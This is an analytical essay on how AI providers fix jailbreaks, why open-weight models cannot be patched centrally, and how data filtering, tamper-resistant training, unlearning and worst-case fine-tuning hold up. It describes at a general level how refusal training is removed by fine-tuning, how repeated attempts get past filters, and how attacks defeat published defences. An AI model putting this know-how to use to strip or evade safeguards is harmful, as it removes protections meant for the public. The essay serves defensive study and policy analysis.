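If a program starts with a fixed number of flaws, each repair leaves fewer to find, so discoveries should become less frequent. One standard model gives the discovery rate at time t as Nbe^(−bt), where N is the original number of flaws and b is how quickly people find them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence of this decline in a US government index of known vulnerabilities.

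Rescorla tested whether the rate of discovering flaws declined in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, with 111 recorded flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. He found no significant downward trend in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data couldn't exclude a constant rate of discovery, but this doesn't show that the rate is constant.

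Two years later, Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with more careful data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long made security a priority. They examined old versions of the source code by hand to find out when each flaw first appeared, then followed the flaws already present in a 1998 release for seven and a half years. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became less frequent. The decline was slow, though, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for the old flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable.

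These results are compatible with Rescorla's, because a decline as slow as OpenBSD's would be easy to miss in noisier data. But fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they couldn't measure how much effort or skill went into the search.

It is unclear whether jailbreaks would run out in the same way. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version studied had not changed since 1998, so repairs had time to add up. Developers replace chatbots much more often. Anthropic, for example, followed Claude Opus 4.6 with 4.7 and then 4.8, and each new version could bring new weaknesses. Retraining a model or classifier may also open a new gap while closing an old one.

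However, the *Rapid Response* experiments showed that developers can sometimes use one reported jailbreak to block many variants, so attackers may run out of new techniques long before they run out of new prompts. A good test would be to keep one version of a chatbot and its safeguards in place for years and see whether a constant search effort turned up fewer and fewer new techniques.

Rescorla also questioned whether people should disclose flaws at all. If there are nearly limitless flaws, a criminal is unlikely to find the same one as a researcher, and publishing it may do more harm than staying silent. In his model, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

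p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that a criminal would find the flaw independently, C_priv is the damage from secret attacks before it becomes public, and C_pub is the damage afterwards. When a critic on a mailing list objected that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that this was an open question.

For the software Rescorla studied, C_pub could be large because many customers took months to install a patch. The provider of a hosted chatbot can protect every user as soon as it has a fix. If it deploys the fix before anyone publishes the jailbreak, C_pub is close to zero, so reporting is worthwhile even when p is small. This assumes that the fix also stops easy variants of the jailbreak.

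### How many jailbreaks are open at once

Even if jailbreaks never run out, faster fixes reduce the number that work at any one time. The average number of jailbreaks that someone has discovered but the provider hasn't fixed equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the average time from discovery to fix.

Suppose people discover four jailbreaks of a chatbot each month. If each stays open for half a month, two are open on average. If each stays open for about three days, a tenth of a month, the average falls to 0.4. If the discoveries happen independently and at random, the chance that at least one jailbreak is open at a given moment is 1 − e^(−L), where L is the average number open. That chance is about 86% when L is 2 and 33% when L is 0.4, so attackers still have frequent opportunities even with the faster fixes.

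| Time from discovery to fix | Average number open | Share of the time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 2 | 86% |
| A tenth of a month | 0.4 | 33% |
| Nine hours | 0.05 | 5% |

The time includes any period before the provider learns of the jailbreak. Suppose one of the four finders each month keeps the technique secret for six months. On average, six of these secret jailbreaks would be open at once. To reduce that number, the provider would have to detect misuse sooner or persuade more finders to report, because producing fixes faster would not help. The calculation also counts trivial and dangerous jailbreaks equally, so a provider should calculate the figure separately for the serious ones.

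Google has cited the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company as saying a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave use "class" to mean a group of related jailbreaks, and the *Rapid Response* results support their view that such a group can be blocked. Google may still be right that removing the underlying weakness will take years. But that doesn't justify turning reports away, because they provide the examples a company needs to block one technique after another while the longer work continues.

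### Costly, narrow and detectable attacks

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust. It tries instead to make jailbreaks hard to find, to limit what each one unlocks, and to find the major ones before criminals do. Safes work in much the same way, since they only need to delay a burglar until the police arrive.

Willison set a stricter standard in May 2025 when he wrote that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". He was discussing prompt injection, but the concern also applies to jailbreaks, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will probably get past a filter that stops 99% of them.

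Such a filter is much more useful if the provider also detects attackers. If it closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker needs about ten accounts to make those 100 attempts, which may be expensive if each account needs a new identity or payment card. But most blocked requests are harmless, so a provider that closed accounts this quickly would lose many honest customers. The provider would need to look for a pattern of deliberate attempts, and also notice when one succeeds, because the attacker can then reuse the technique.

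Making jailbreaking harder works best against harms such as network intrusions, which take many successful requests, so the attacker may need several narrow jailbreaks and the provider has many chances to step in. But some attackers will switch to a less protected model, so the provider's own figures may overstate the benefit to the public.

The approach is much less reassuring when a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose a determined attacker has only a one in 10,000 chance of getting the answer despite the safeguards, and 100 such attackers try each year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year, and nearly 10% over ten years. A bank might accept those odds for a case of card fraud, but they would be unacceptable for an answer that let someone kill a million people.

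An attacker usually lacks more than a chatbot's answer. Making a biological weapon, for example, also takes materials and practical skill, so the chance of a catastrophe is lower than the chance of a jailbreak. It is hard to say how much lower, and the gap may shrink as models get better at helping with the practical work. A provider may therefore have to block far more on the most dangerous subjects than it does on others, as Anthropic did when it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model at Fable 5's launch. Honest researchers then lose a useful tool unless the provider can verify them.

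## Why public weights cannot be patched centrally

Blocking requests, banning accounts and verifying users all require a provider that stands between the user and the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has no such provider. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone use it.

### One report, two models

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude Fable 5, a closed model, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The table shows what each developer could do about this hypothetical jailbreak.

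| | Closed model (Fable 5) | Open-weight model (GLM-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs to be told | Anthropic | Z.ai, every company that hosts the model or has built on it, and private users whom nobody can list |
| Who can change what | Anthropic can change the instructions, classifiers, access rules and weights | Z.ai can change its own service and publish new weights, and everyone else can change their own copy |
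| Who receives the fix | Every user, though cloud partners' customers may wait longer | Users of Z.ai's service, and anyone who chooses to install the new version |
| What happens to the old version | Anthropic can retire it | It keeps working wherever someone has a copy |
| What happens if no fix works | Anthropic can switch the model off | Z.ai can take down its download page, but existing copies keep running |

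Even telling the right people about a jailbreak is difficult. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer a public model to its customers. Other companies build products on these models. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A researcher who reported a Kimi jailbreak to Moonshot AI might not think to tell Cursor's maker too.

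The weights are a file of numbers, and nothing in the file checks for updates. A corrected version is a separate file. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. According to its page for GLM-5.3, both use the same base model, and all the improvements come from later training. The release did not change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already had.

Derivatives are even harder to correct. A company that has fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on its own documents has weights that differ from both of Z.ai's versions. To benefit from a correction, it would normally have to start from the new version, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. It may also have chosen an open-weight model to avoid this kind of disruption. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says one benefit of open weights is that the provider cannot change or retire them.

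A company that runs its own web server also has to install patches itself, but it wants them because the flaws put its own data at risk. Airbnb likewise has a reason to fix a jailbreak in its customer service agent, which strangers could abuse. A criminal running GLM-5.2 at home has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse more often. So people who run the model for others install the fix, but many of the people it was meant to stop do not.

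### Leaving the safeguards out

Anyone running a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers, even if the developer published good ones alongside the weights. The developer also can't monitor conversations or ban users, because it has no access to the conversations and users don't need accounts with it.

A downloaded model includes its refusal training, but fine-tuning can remove it. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but also noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The resistance is still useful to a business whose customers can only type prompts.

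Some open-weight models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive cybersecurity and in biology with both good and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

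A developer can't withdraw published weights because it doesn't know where the copies are and has no connection to them. The US order that took Fable 5 offline worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

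### The "15 times easier" figure

According to FAR.AI's written summary of a talk on jailbreaks by Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The transcript doesn't contain this figure. Davies says only that there has been "much, much less progress" when attackers can manipulate the weights directly. Another summary of the talk on the same website leaves the number out.

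The figure may come from one of his slides. If so, it is probably a ratio of attack times, since he used time as his measure throughout the talk. That ratio would depend heavily on the models compared, because his times for different providers' latest models varied by a factor of about ten. Without knowing which models the institute tested, and on which requests, readers can't treat 15 as a general estimate.

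A ratio of attack times may also understate the difference, because one person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered weights. Everyone who downloads them then has a model that needs no jailbreak.

### Between closed and open

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them. Z.ai and the cloud companies that offer GLM-5.2 can each fix a jailbreak for their own customers, in the same ways as Anthropic. This is worth doing because the largest models need expensive hardware, so many would-be attackers will rent access instead of buying the hardware. But attackers can choose the host with the weakest safeguards, and hardware becomes less of an obstacle over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year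 or less.

GLM-5.3 was effectively a closed model for its first two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered it so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it delayed releasing the weights and gave access only to selected security partners. If the partners had found a jailbreak during those two weeks, Z.ai could have retrained the model before anyone downloaded it. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would lose control over how people used or modified the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting access rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

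A closed model can also become public by accident or theft. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. After a leak, the developer can still fix its own service, and reputable hosts would probably refuse to offer the stolen copy. But criminals who have the copy could use it much as if the developer had published it. A leak of Fable 5 would be especially serious, because without its classifiers a thief would have something close to Mythos 5.

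Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, want a closed model installed on their own machines so that no data leaves the building. The vendor knows who these customers are and can require them by contract to install updates. It can also encrypt the weights to make copying harder. A fix may still arrive late, particularly if the customer keeps its network off the internet for security, and the vendor may be unable to check that the classifiers are running. The small patch that Arif and colleagues designed would suit these customers, who don't want to remove it. But the weights could leak from any of these installations. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

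### What a closed model's fix is worth

Fixing a closed model does less good if an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight one. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight series, could reproduce the outputs in the Amazon report. An attacker who wanted only those outputs could still get them from Kimi after the fix. The new classifier is still useful for protecting capabilities that Fable 5 has and Kimi lacks.

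Researchers measure how long such an advantage lasts as a lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the date a closed model first reached the same score. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60, so a short lag doesn't mean that open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones.

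The published estimates range from about three to seven months.

| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
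| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI's earlier tests put the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's general estimates of the lag rose slightly, from three months to four. The two groups use different tests, so it is hard to say whether open-weight models are catching up overall.

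The lag also depends on the task. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and the closed models' safeguards may have lowered their scores by refusing some tasks. Still, an open-weight model may already match the best closed models at finding flaws while remaining months behind at exploiting them.

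Closed models still had a clear lead on the most dangerous cyber tasks in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of a newer Moonshot AI model. Kimi K3 could not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks involving the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI has since released the weights.

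These figures give a rough idea of how long a fix stays useful. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with its new classifier 22 days after the model's launch. If open-weight models take four to seven months to match Fable 5, nobody will be able to download the abilities that the fix protects for another three to six months. If a similar fix came eight months after launch, people could already download those abilities. The calculation assumes that past lags will continue, and AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

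A fix to a closed chatbot has some value even after an open-weight model catches up. Many people who misuse a chatbot are opportunists who will not look for another model, and a provider that blocks them can also investigate their accounts. But a determined attacker may save money by switching. AISI paid about $85 for a long run of its simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates that the same run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

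The delay is most useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without the safeguards. Defenders may have to work faster than they are used to. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet sent them to users.

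### The case for open weights

The same lack of central control has advantages. Outsiders can study the numbers inside an open-weight model, which they normally can't do with a closed one, and AISI's Model Transparency team needs this access for some of its safety research. Old versions also remain available, so if a developer claims to have fixed a jailbreak in an open-weight model, anyone can run the old and new versions side by side. With a closed model, they can do this only if the developer keeps the old version online.

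A business that discovers a jailbreak in its copy can also repair it without waiting for the developer, by retraining the model or putting a classifier in front of it. Mistral has released Shieldstral for this purpose, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But each repair protects only one service, and a small company may have nobody who can do the work.

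No single company or government can cut off everyone's access to an open-weight model either, the way Fable 5's users were cut off in June. A month later, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, benefited from this independence. While investigating a break-in by AI agents, it gave its logs to hosted models for analysis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests, which contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's systems.

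Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A trusted-access programme might have solved the blocking problem if Hugging Face had joined one beforehand, though it would still have had to send the logs to someone else. Axios describes the incident as a breach involving OpenAI's models, so the attackers had not needed open weights.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. His objection is strongest for organisations with few technical staff. Hugging Face had the hardware and experts to use a powerful model, but these organisations may get little benefit from one that they could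 in theory download.

### US policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government gather evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The most capable open-weight models have since become far better at cyberattacks, but the government still supports open release. In November 2026 a White House official described "strong support" for open-weight models as long-standing policy, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

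Over the summer, the administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published its testing framework, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. If the exemption stands, the government will be in the odd position of testing models that developers can repair or withdraw after release, while skipping those in which a problem found late will stay in circulation.

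Both sides of the industry debate have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft and Palantir were among the companies that signed it. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people use public information to make biological weapons.

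Officials are more worried about Chinese models than about open weights in general. The administration is considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, and two Republican House committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Neither measure would fix a jailbreak or remove copies that criminals already have, though both might reduce how many businesses depend on these models.

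The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, in return for legal protection when they cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The evaluators would need to be strict, because a weakness they missed could remain in every copy whose owner chose not to update it.

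## Safeguards built in before weights are released

The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that some people will keep the first version it publishes, run it without classifiers and fine-tune it. A safeguard against them has to be in the weights at release and survive fine-tuning. Researchers have tried three ways to build one: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to resist tampering, and removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. A developer can also attack its own model before release to see how dangerous it could become, and release it in stages.

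### Filtering the training data

A jailbreak can't extract a fact that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering text on certain areas of biology out of the training data would leave a model ignorant of them, and whether it would stay ignorant when someone tried to teach it. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, including one on unfiltered data for comparison.

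The filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then scored the rest and removed those above a threshold. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set.

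The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

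The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences, added after the main training, had failed within several hundred.

The attack is still small in absolute terms. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they think attackers may struggle to find good training material. The biology text they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how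 much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A second defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented them from using the abstract this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

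O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could simply read it. That is reassuring if the document gives clear instructions, but less so if a novice needs a capable model to explain a technical paper or combine several. A filtered model's ability to use documents it is given is a weakness, but it can also be useful. A hospital laboratory could get the model's help with its own virology papers, and a company hosting such a model could offer a library of sensitive documents only to verified users.

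### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering seems to work for specialist knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents. It works less well for general behaviour such as writing insults, which requires no rare facts. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar distinction between broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems more effective, and narrower behaviours.

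Image generators have the same problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models still produced unsafe images after researchers removed every training image that their filter labelled unsafe. Further training on only safe images made the models produce unsafe images more often. The filtered biology models, by contrast, learned none of the missing biology when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text.

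Cybersecurity text may also be hard to filter, because removing material about finding software flaws could make the model worse at writing and repairing programs. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments covered only biology.

A filter that removes whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing individual tokens instead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger, so the trend may not hold for them.

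Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Outsiders can therefore at least partly undo the exclusion, but this result doesn't show how capable an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

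Chatbot makers describe a wide range of training data filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The company reused filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous biology content, and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half.

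Halving the biology data seems to have achieved little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. The two did about equally well on biology tests. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter was meant to remove every document that mentioned the targeted facts, because a model can probably learn most facts from half the documents that mention them.

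### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes how a model responds without removing what it knows. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards harder to undo by simulating the attack during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats a cycle. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy as an attacker would, measures how much dangerous ability has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. They ran 750 cycles to protect against dangerous knowledge, with simulated attacks of 64 steps.

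The method looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average of L₁(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ is high when an attacked copy has recovered the dangerous ability, and L₂ is high when the original model has become worse at ordinary tasks. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ according to how much they care about each problem.

The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it disrupted the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its predictions over many possible words. This eventually held up through the whole simulated attack.

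The researchers applied TAR to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, then attacked the modified model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most lasting 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions, where random guessing would average 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | Dangerous knowledge, TAR after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
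|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The protection was strong, but it lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the defence was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning unlike those in the simulations.

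Later tests found that this weakness was serious. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on TAR and another defence, making small changes to the attacks such as a different random starting point or prompt format. These changes overturned the original conclusions. *A Few Steps Further* extends the tests to six defences and tracks how their protection weakens as an attacker keeps training the model.

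Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, as a patient attacker might, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing the responses were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

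The published TAR model did somewhat better than the undefended one, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But before any attack it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from ignoring the required answer format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

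TAR did better against a much weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. A tuned version of TAR cut the harm score from 0.39 to 0.22 on one model. This protection could help a business that fine-tunes a model on a large set of documents without noticing that a few are harmful, but a determined attacker could run more than 64 steps.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands of steps or more, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* is newer than most of these defences, and its 10,000-step result also comes from its own researchers, who warn that better attacks might extract more.

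### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. If it worked, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability just before release would not have to retrain the model from scratch. *K-Bench* (2026) describes two families of methods. One changes the weights, for example by training the model to do badly on the unwanted material. The other leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs, so someone with a downloaded copy can probably skip the intervention.

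It is hard to tell whether an unlearning method has erased knowledge or only hidden it. If a model answers correctly after someone fine-tunes it on the missing facts, it may have learned them again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned the model on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested it on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Any improvement on the second set had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

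For facts the model had learned in its original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly before unlearning and 30 afterwards, it would return to about 70 without anyone teaching it any of the tested facts.

Tamirisa and colleagues found similar results. RMU, a well-known unlearning method, reduced accuracy on the dangerous biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to guessing, but accuracy averaged 64.9% after the fine-tuning attacks. Circuit breaking was even weaker in one respect, because O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, so an attacker would not need to collect special training data.

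Researchers have had more success with unlearning as an intermediate step. They apply unlearning to one model, then train a new model from scratch to imitate its outputs. Knowledge that remains hidden in the first model does not pass to the new one because the first model no longer expresses it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. The experiments that O'Brien and colleagues describe used models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. Training a large model this way would also give up much of the saving that made unlearning attractive.

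### Testing the worst case

Built-in safeguards may fail, so a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

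Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities, so they did not count refusal training as a safeguard when they estimated the worst case. They then made one version as good as they could at biology, with access to a web browser, and another as good as they could at security challenges.

They compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Comparing it with o3 indicated how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. Comparing it with the open-weight models indicated how much the release would add to what people could already download.

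The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

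The extra training barely helped with cybersecurity. None of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints, and gpt-oss failed mostly because of general faults such as poor time management. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but did not significantly advance what was already possible, and the results contributed to its decision to release the weights. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly good, though OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with them. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because an attacker could collect better training data, build better tools around the model or train it on the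 documents OpenAI had filtered out.

Comparing each new model with those already available can also hide a large total increase in risk. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level, at which point developers would need new safeguards.

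Few other developers had published comparable tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Meta, for instance, generally published no figures for the dangerous abilities of its Llama models. Companies may have run such tests privately, but outsiders could not check them.

### Costs and corrections

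The table compares the four measures. Whichever a developer uses, old copies keep any error it made.

| Measure | What it protects | Cost in useful ability | How it fails | Correcting an error after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Specialist knowledge | None found on unrelated subjects, but honest users lose the filtered subject | The user supplies the information, or fine-tunes on enough good material | Filter again and train a new model from scratch |
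| Tamper-resistant training | Knowledge or refusals | About 11 points on other subjects in the first study, more in a later test | The attack differs from the simulated ones, or lasts longer | Repeat the training with the new attack and publish a new version |
| Unlearning | Knowledge in a finished model | One or two points for the better methods in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests | Fine-tuning brings most of the knowledge back | Repeat the removal and publish a new version |
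| Worst-case testing | Nothing directly, but it informs the decision to release | None | Attackers find a better method than the testers did | Warn defenders and hold back the next model |

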